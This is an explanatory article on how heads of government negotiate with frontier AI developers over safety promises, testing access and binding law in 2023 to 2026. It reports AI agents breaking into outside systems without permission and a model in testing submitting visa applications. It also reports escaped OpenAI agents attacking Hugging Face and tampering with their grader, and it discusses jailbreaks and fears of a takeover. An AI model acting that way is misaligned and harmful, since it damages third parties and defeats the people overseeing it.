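# Direct engagement between heads of government and frontier AI developers on safety and access

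## Who negotiates with whom, and over what

Since 2023, presidents and prime ministers have dealt directly with the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They ask them for promises about safety, seek their support for international rules, and bargain over who may examine or use a model. For example, on Saturday 28 November 2026, Andy Burnham, British prime minister since July, spoke to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, and to Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham pressed both men on what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace of progress concerned them, and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, in the following days.

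On the Monday, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of MPs that questions the prime minister, that countries must urgently agree to keep humans in control of AI. He wants the G20 countries to sign an AI safety agreement, the Manchester Compact, in November 2027. He drew on a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. AISI believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though this was "highly uncertain", The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

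### What each side holds

Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Most are American, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, has an American parent. These companies deal with heads of government, such as prime ministers and executive presidents, and with their officials.

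Developers hold the models and most of the knowledge about them. Government specialists can study an unreleased model only after its developer gives them access. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff, but Burnham still had to ask two executives what was happening in their laboratories. Some of the government's expertise also comes from the industry. AISI's chief technology officer at that time, who also advised the prime minister on AI, had previously led a team at OpenAI.

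Developers are also usually the first to know when something has gone wrong or might. According to people involved in the discussions, Anthropic's leaders told the White House in March 2026 that their new AI system was an "unstoppable weapon" (Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). A head of government can't easily judge such a claim alone, because the company has the best evidence on whether it is an honest warning or advertising.

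Leaders have legal power over developers, and they also control resources developers need to grow. The Wilson Center's audit of American policy lists several examples. The federal purchasing agency has negotiated terms on which departments can use commercial AI systems. The Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites that might host data centres and selected four for a first round. The federal energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Electricity may be the most valuable of these resources, since Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have both described energy as a bottleneck. The government can also restrict exports, which lets it decide whether a developer may serve foreign customers at all.

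Much of what Washington can offer developers, such as land and power, is awkward to use as pressure for safety. The Trump administration's stated aim is to win a race for global dominance in AI, and a president who withheld land or power to extract a safety promise would slow his own programme. The Wilson Center also found no completed data centres or delivered megawatts that it could credit to the plan, so much of the offer does not yet exist. Export restrictions, by contrast, take effect at once and cost the government little to impose, although they too conflict with the administration's aims, which include selling American technology abroad.

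Legitimacy is harder to measure. British voters can remove Burnham but not Amodei, a difference Burnham drew on when he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Legitimacy is also of some use to developers, because a company with government testing or a signed agreement can cite it when customers and legislators ask why they should trust the company.

Some leaders hold more of these assets than others. A developer's home government has the strongest position, and for most frontier developers that is the United States government. Britain is closer to a middle power, a country with diplomatic and economic weight but no leading frontier developer of its own. Burnham can offer a market, sites for data centres and the services of a respected testing body, but he cannot tell Anthropic whom it may sell to in France.

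### Promises, rules and access

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise about how it will test, secure, monitor or release its models, and the developer faces no legal penalty for breaking it. The best-known current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six company executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that the companies agreed, at a meeting with American officials on 3 December, to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models.

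Only governments, not developers, can agree international rules such as the Manchester Compact. Burnham's talks with Amodei and Hassabis could give him information and perhaps their public support, but the leader whose signature matters most is Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The Associated Press reported both leaders' positions together in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

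Two forms of access are often confused. Testing access is permission for a government body to examine a model, usually before release. Use access is permission for a government, a company or the public to use the model for their own purposes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was examined under testing access. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

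The clearest case involving use access comes from the United States, where the Trump administration placed a temporary export control on an Anthropic model in June 2026, which limited its use by non-Americans. An export control is a law that requires a government licence before anyone sends a technology abroad or shows it to foreigners. The Wilson Center writes that the administration acted after Anthropic's partners flagged jailbreaks, which are ways to get around the safeguards a developer builds into a model.

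Access can mean permission to test a model or permission to use it, and a government can have one without the other. British specialists might examine a model that British hospitals and banks are not allowed to use, and a ministry might buy a model that no government body has tested. A leader who announces "access" after meeting a developer may therefore have obtained much less than the word suggests.

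### Testing a model before release

In pre-release testing, a developer gives government specialists early access to a model. The specialists set it tasks that show how it could be misused, such as breaking into a simulated computer network or helping to design a chemical weapon. They also try to get past its safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. They report the weaknesses to the developer, which can fix them, delay the release or release the model anyway. The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) states that developers have used AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, and that testing continues after a model is on sale.

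Developers often give testers models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testing a model that refuses every request shows very little about what would happen once someone got around the refusals. In the United States, some of this testing can take place in classified settings, where officials can use knowledge of weapons or computer vulnerabilities that they would not share with a company.

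A clean test result is only limited evidence that an AI system is safe. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction), told the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents behave in the real world. Older methods checked only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss serious mistakes it made along the way.

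Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the OECD, it was the first government-backed body of its kind and the model for later ones in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. By early February 2024 it had begun testing models before release, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30. Keir Starmer's government gave it its present name in early 2025 and expanded its work on cyber attacks and other hostile uses of AI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has a budget of £66 million a year.

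Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

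This autumn the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older name is still the familiar one. According to NIST's description of the center, its tasks go well beyond testing and include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". British or Australian officials who treat CAISI as a fellow safety tester should keep this other role in mind.

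CAISI is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The Associated Press (AP) found in November 2026 that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Neither CAISI nor AISI licenses models. Developers take part voluntarily, and neither body can block a release by itself.

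### How firmly each instrument binds

What a leader gains from a negotiation depends heavily on the kind of document that records it. A voluntary commitment binds a developer only through its reputation and its wish to stay on good terms with the government. A breach may bring bad press or an angry phone call, but the commitment itself carries no fine. Outsiders can judge compliance only if they know what the company promised, and sometimes they don't. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released the text a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

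A memorandum of understanding is more specific. It is a written agreement on how a company and an agency will work together, covering, for instance, which models the agency will see and how it will protect them. Such memoranda usually record intentions, and courts will not normally enforce them unless they contain binding terms. They are also easy to reopen. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and by May 2026 the parties had renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

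An executive order is an instruction from the American president to federal agencies. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI (2023) gave the secretary of commerce 270 days to produce guidelines for safe development. An order can bind companies only where Congress has already given the president power over them. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from developers of the largest models. A later president can revoke an order, as Donald Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

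In late September Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their official communications. Companies did not have to comply, but Musk said he would rename his AI business to match, as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It can create binding rules, which a regulator or court can enforce against a company, and it stays in force after a change of leader unless the legislature repeals it or, in some countries, a court strikes it down. Burnham has asked AI developers to report incidents quickly. By contrast, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, once Parliament passes it, will require the organisations it covers, including data centres, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for those that fail to comply.

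Statutes take a long time to pass, however, and a leader cannot produce one in a meeting. This largely explains why so much direct engagement has ended in promises and memoranda.

### From the White House in 2023 to December 2026

President Biden's White House set the pattern for direct talks with AI developers. On 4 May 2023 Vice-President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI there, and Biden joined for part of the meeting. On 21 July he announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. On 1 and 2 November British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which brought together company executives and governments, including China's.

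Britain and South Korea held a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed further commitments. Safety was no longer the headline subject of the next two summits. President Emmanuel Macron called his Paris meeting of February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called the New Delhi meeting of February 2026 the AI Impact Summit. The gaps between summits also grew, from six months to nine and then to twelve.

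Contact has been much more frequent since June 2026, and much of it has concerned hacking. Models had become good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and some developers' own agents had used that skill on outside systems without authorisation. The White House completed its framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models only weeks after rogue agents had breached companies, as Stanciuc noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

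In September Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, revealed that OpenAI had breached an Australian government website in June. He had spoken to Altman, the company's chief executive, to convey "Australia's extreme concern", as Zimmermann reported in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (2026). In this case the breach clearly prompted the contact. The Accord followed at the end of September, then a White House task force on AI, then Burnham's talks and the December meeting in Washington.

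Burnham's concerns went beyond hacking. AISI's letter to him dealt mainly with recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems building their successors without human involvement, which AISI thought had come much closer in recent months. He was also concerned about the attack that forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline in late November. He told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not yet identified them, and no public evidence so far links the attack to a developer's own agents.

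## The view that voluntary commitments to a leader are enough

President Trump thinks a leader should get developers to promise publicly to keep their models safe and then leave them to do it, an approach he calls "self-policing". Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, have promoted it to other governments. Its supporters in the industry include Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

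Supporters of voluntary commitments mean different things by "enough". Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, so for him the commitments take the place of law. Others see them as a first stage, after which Congress might make them legally binding.

### Why leave the work to developers

Leaders can obtain voluntary commitments quickly. On 29 September 2026, six of the technology executives at a White House lunch signed the Accord as the meeting ended. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, while Congress is still considering a bill with similar contents. Signatories can also revise a voluntary standard whenever models change, without waiting for a legislature. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington,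 bases much of its support on this flexibility.

Developers also know their models better than any official does. Huang has said that companies, rather than public officials, should be responsible for making their products safe. Officials with less knowledge of a model may require the wrong test or forbid something harmless. According to El Cronista, Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's task force on AI, has drawn a comparison to finance, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission developed their risk models jointly with financial firms. His comparison supports consulting companies more than it supports letting them police themselves, since both regulators can punish a firm that ignores them.

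Another argument is that a rule binding only American developers slows them down while leaving their Chinese competitors alone. Trump made this argument in a December 2025 executive order that called for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework" to sustain American dominance in AI. The order targeted state laws in particular. It directed the attorney general to set up a team to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous, as Mondaq explained in *President Trump Issues Executive Order*.

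But competition weakens promises too. A developer that fears losing the race has a reason to neglect any commitment that slows it down, and that reason grows stronger as the race gets closer. Huang answers that safety is good for business. "Trust and innovation are not in conflict," he said at the White House. "Safety is how trust is earned." This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that damages their files, but less convincing for dangers that fall mainly on people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a biological weapon.

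Supporters also fear that badly timed rules can do damage. Huang advised governments in September to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm", according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). A legislature that acts before it understands a risk may lock in a poor remedy, and people lose the benefits of any product it delays. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if regulation slowed developers down, which gives Huang an interest in this argument but doesn't make him wrong.

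By the time Huang spoke, developers' own agents had already broken into outside systems. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, raised those attacks at the same G20 meeting and said governments would have to coordinate closely. Huang's test seems to permit a rule against that kind of harm. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump on AI, opposes new regulators for a different reason, arguing that "a thicket of laws" already applies to the technology.

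### The Accord, layer by layer

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is one page long. In it, the companies promise four "layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune quoted at length in *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

The first layer is internal controls. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also promises to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The controls apply during training as well as after release, which matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. For example, an Anthropic model still in testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department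 spokesman quoted by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems. Banks and other large companies have long separated the people who run a control from the people who check it, because staff who built a system are poorly placed to find its faults. The companies have only promised to "empower" the team, and the Accord contains no rule on how large it must be or whether it can stop a release.

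The third layer is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended. The auditor examines the company's controls and need not test the model itself, so a developer could pass its audit with controls that work reliably as designed but were designed for too few dangers. The term "or evaluator" allows for research groups that do test models directly, but a company can choose a more conventional auditor instead.

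A committee of independent directors on the company's board sits at the top. It receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and makes sure the company acts on their findings. An engineer's warning should therefore reach people who have a legal duty to the company but are not responsible for shipping a product. Such directors vary in how independent they are in practice. In November Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive after its chairman had said the company would not rehire him. The reversal followed lobbying by Trump, as The Straits Times reported in *The Nvidia board members who reinstated Jensen Huang*. Two of the directors had served since 1993, the year Nvidia was founded. The dispute concerned Huang's personal conduct, not model safety, but it shows that a board can change its mind under pressure from the president who brokered the Accord.

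Trump signed the document with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a speech at the company's developer conference that day.

Several other executives attended the meeting but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. Nadella's missing signature is the most surprising, since Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

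The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the controls and audits whether or not the law required it. Neither statement obliges anyone to support a bill, so people on different sides could sign the same page and describe it differently afterwards. Trump likened it to a constitution and called it "morally binding". Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

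### What the companies did not promise

The Accord includes no common method for testing models and no auditor appointed by the government, as Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*. Each company picks its own auditor. Cato counts this as a strength, because it avoids the delays and rigidity of government licensing. But a company can look for a lenient auditor, and that auditor will want to keep the client. Without a shared method, different companies' audits will also be hard to compare.

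The companies also did not promise to publish anything. Reports go to the board committee, so the public may learn only that an audit took place. A company that skips a layer faces no penalty. Cato's analysts, who favour the approach, still ask who will decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether a clean audit protects the company from government action.

The Accord's commitments also do not cover new developers that have not signed it, though the signatories wrote as if for everyone "training and deploying frontier models". The law firm Crowell & Moring observes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that far more companies deploy models than train them, and that it is unclear whether deployers will adopt the same controls. Smaller companies did not help write the Accord, but if it becomes the industry standard, they will have to meet expectations set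 by their largest competitors.

### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials that deals with AI companies for the government. Its leader, Clayton, oversees the American intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence and previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Clayton would run it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. The other members are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

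The White House's AI task force held its first meeting in mid-October and adopted a charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It also asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and the control of models. Clayton told CNBC that officials had "set out a protocol and path for making sure those Accords are implemented", as quoted in RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role in regulating it, which puts the deadline in February 2027.

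The task force told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The companies had not promised in September to report incidents. The task force's first action followed the episode with the visa applications. Supporters of the voluntary approach can fairly cite the new demand as an example of the approach's speed, since officials made it within two weeks of the group's creation. The demand also sounds much less voluntary than the Accord. Yet when Trump announced the group, he gave it no stated power to enforce the Accord, and the warning carried no fine.

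The Accord contained no dates. The task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December, and they agreed on dates. The White House gave the following timetable in a statement that Reuters quoted.

| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Internal team | Form the team | |
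| External auditor | Hire the auditor | |
| Board committee | | Aim to hold a meeting that reviews compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check. Anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor, but nobody could have said in October whether its controls were "robust". However, the dates cover only the early steps. The companies must hire auditors by 31 December but have no deadline for finishing an audit, as Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The standards due in January are each company's own. The companies have promised only to try to have the board committee meet, since the White House wrote that they "will aim to" do so.

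According to Faisal, the companies are also due to submit plans for addressing cybersecurity and biosecurity risks by the end of December, and the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. A single channel is convenient for both sides, but it may make it harder for outsiders to tell which company resisted a request.

The government and the companies used the same meeting to calm fears about encryption. They repeated the government's assessment that the companies' recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the security of cryptography.

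### The same view abroad

The administration has urged other governments to take a similar approach. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios led the American delegation and rejected global governance of AI in favour of what the White House called "real AI sovereignty" (*U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, White House, 2026). In this sense, sovereignty means that each country adopts the technology and makes its own policy, with no international body above it.

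The main success of this campaign came in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where Kratsios and Lutnick hosted the G20's technology ministers on 1 and 2 September. Altman and Huang attended in person, and Musk, Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis spoke by video. All G20 members, including China and Russia, backed a non-binding American text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). Lutnick said that getting everyone to agree was an "enormous amount of work". Trump plans to present the Principles to the G20's leaders for formal adoption this month at his golf club in Doral, Florida.

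The key passage, in the part on technology adoption, says governments should "focus any new regulation on novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address" rather than duplicate existing protections. Where possible, they should apply existing sector rules, so that a medical regulator, for example, would handle medical AI. They should also count the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when weighing a rule. This last point restates Huang's worry about premature regulation in diplomatic language.

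The final text of the Principles never mentions AI by name and does not ask members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, although reports at the time described it that way. The United States certainly wanted such a request. Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that it would press other members not to set up new AI regulators. Ministers also agreed to apply the Principles flexibly and to respect each member's legal framework. This probably explains how the European Union, which has its own AI law, could support them. A government that wants a new AI regulator can argue that AI raises the kind of novel problem the Principles describe.

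The unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence for the voluntary approach than the headlines suggested. Twenty governments agreed that new rules should fill gaps but did not settle how large those gaps are. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* argues that the Principles put the burden on existing agencies that are ill-equipped for autonomous systems. The text may matter more for the clause in which ministers call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". Burnham will have to work around that clause when he asks the same countries to sign the Manchester Compact next year, although ministers also allowed for "engagement in international discussions".

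The administration had not settled its own policy either. While it urged other countries to hold off, officials in Washington were debating a new AI body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Commerce Department and Kratsios's office were also competing for influence over AI policy, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*. A White House spokesperson called the report of a rift "fake news".

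Ministers in Chapel Hill also promoted *The AI Prosperity Compact* (US Commerce Department, 2026). Unlike Burnham's proposed agreement, it deals with jobs. A company, university or research institution fills in its name and pledges, "on a voluntary basis", to invest in training that prepares workers for a labour market changed by AI. The compact contains no safety commitments, sums of money or dates. The administration uses voluntary pledges for both employment and safety.

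### Liability in place of penalties

The obvious objection to self-policing is that a company could miss every date agreed in December without paying a fine. The objection is most serious when keeping a promise becomes expensive. Suppose an auditor finds a fault in a company's monitoring a week before a major release. Delaying the release would lose the company customers, and the Accord sets no penalty for going ahead. Concern for its reputation might still hold the company back, but how much depends partly on whether developers kept the similar promises they made to President Biden in 2023.

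Cato replies that the government can enforce the Accord through the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive the public. A developer that announces a commitment and then ignores it may be breaking existing law. The December dates help because it is easier to prove that a company hired no auditor than that its controls weren't "robust". But the FTC would have to choose to bring the case. Ferguson, its chairman, helps lead the task force negotiating with the companies, so he knows the promises well and has a stake in presenting them as a success.

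Courts offer a second route. After an accident, judges would have to decide whether the developer had been careless or had met a danger nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and audit reports and committee minutes would help them decide. A director who has read a written warning can't easily claim ignorance later, and knowing this may make the board act sooner. Cato adds that judges could come to treat the four layers as normal industry practice, which would put pressure on companies that never signed.

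This is a real incentive, and probably the best answer to the charge that the Accord has no force. But it works slowly, since a court has to hear a case before anyone knows what the standard is, and it works only after someone has been hurt. Compensation may be an adequate remedy for a hacked company, but no developer could pay enough for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter developers less than the scale of the harm requires.

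Cato also worries about the opposite problem, that the government might punish companies too freely. Because the Accord sets no limits on official action, an administration could respond to a disappointing audit with a lawsuit, with an export control like the one it placed on Anthropic's models in June, or with nothing at all. Companies that accepted a voluntary deal to escape heavy regulation may end up depending on the president's goodwill instead. A statute would at least specify the penalty.

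Supporters also argue that promises help lawmakers prepare to legislate. If six companies spend 2027 working with auditors, Congress will learn which kinds of audit find problems and how much each kind costs, and will write a better statute. Clayton has said his group will consider what Congress could do. Illinois already requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. This is a good argument for making promises first, but Trump cannot easily use it, because he has ruled out federal regulation and his December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws.

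Even self-policing may need help from the law, because American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to "pace" the technology's development.

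## The view that commitments must become law

Many people who welcome talks between leaders and developers, including some who run the companies involved, think the talks are worth little unless they end in binding rules. Dario Amodei signed the Accord in September 2026, and on 30 November he asked Congress for a law that would go much further. Members of Congress from both parties, state legislators and a committee of the British Parliament also want statutes, though they disagree about how strict the rules should be.

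### Why a promise may not last

A developer can drop a promise when a rival pulls ahead and the promise becomes harder to keep. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the Accord but argues that one company breaking its commitments is enough to endanger the public. If one model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the victims are not protected by the fact that five other companies' models would have refused.

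Competition also penalises careful companies. Suppose a developer spends three extra months testing a model while a rival releases a similar one immediately. The rival wins the customers and uses the revenue to train its next model, so the careful company must cut its testing or fall behind. A legal duty imposes the same delay on both. Amodei wrote in September that regulation is the most effective way to slow development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, quotes this passage critically.

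Amodei (2026) doesn't think competition always lowers standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then became much more interested in those practices. This may well work on companies that want the same recruits, but it gives a leader no influence over those that don't.

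A promise to a leader also loses much of its force when the leader leaves office. The next president will have no duty to check whether anyone kept the Accord, just as Trump had no duty to keep Biden's executive order. A statute would remain in force, but a hostile president could appoint officials unwilling to enforce it. The Wilson Center looks to Congress for "durable authority" and money where executive action isn't enough.

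Companies may need a law before they can make the most demanding promises. If competitors agree to slow down together, a court could treat the deal as an agreement to restrict output, which the main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing exemptions give only partial protection and advises companies to involve the government and perhaps seek a new exemption from Congress.

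### The developers' plans of June and July

Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found much agreement among Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis. All three want frontier models to be independently tested before release. They want a single body to set standards, certify that companies meet them and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. They would put the United States in charge and exempt less powerful models.

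They disagreed about how much power the federal government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. Under his June plan, models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo mandatory tests for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could run the tests, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects could run them.

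The agency could block a model only because of those four dangers, and Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism. That limit matters under any president who bargains with developers in person, because an official who can stop a release for any reason can also punish a company that has annoyed the White House.

Amodei used to favor lighter regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security. His reasoning resembles Jensen Huang's advice to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm, but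 Amodei thinks the evidence now exists.

The developers' plans also differ on how far federal law would preempt, or override, state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined the plan OpenAI published in June and found its proposals on preemption far more detailed than those on how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would assess the models. If Congress enacted preemption first and never enacted the rest, developers would face less regulation than they do now. The framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside Amodei's essay, would limit preemption to the safety functions covered by the federal law and leave states free to act on child safety and consumer protection.

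On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. A company that calls for national rules may want them in addition to state laws or in place of them.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued at greater length for slowing down and gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. Second, in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents also tried to tamper with the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. The July attack showed that agents could cooperate on something nobody had asked them to do, but it does not prove his forecast.

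He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law required it. Democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He used "pacing" to mean taking long enough over each model to make it safe, and he ruled out a halt to training.

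Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman called it a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether a company follows the practices it describes in public, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks.

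Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on its models' risks, but Dario Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator inside the company can notice what the reports leave out. Six researchers from METR, which tests frontier models, have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the pledge but thinks the companies have given evaluators less access than an employee would get, because they want to protect their trade secrets. No law defines "employee-like access", so each company can decide how much it covers.

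"Passing laws can take time," Amodei wrote in September, so companies should set standards together without waiting for Congress (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). In his second essay, on 30 November, he described what the law should contain. The table compares his five principles with what Anthropic does or plans to do voluntarily.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's own practice |
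|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains a model or uses it internally, as well as before release | Has begun assessing internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or outside bodies they license | Has a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's at every frontier developer | Six METR researchers since mid-October |
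| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve future ones | Plans to try a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | Power to block training or use if capabilities pass a threshold and safeguards haven't kept up | Has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks |

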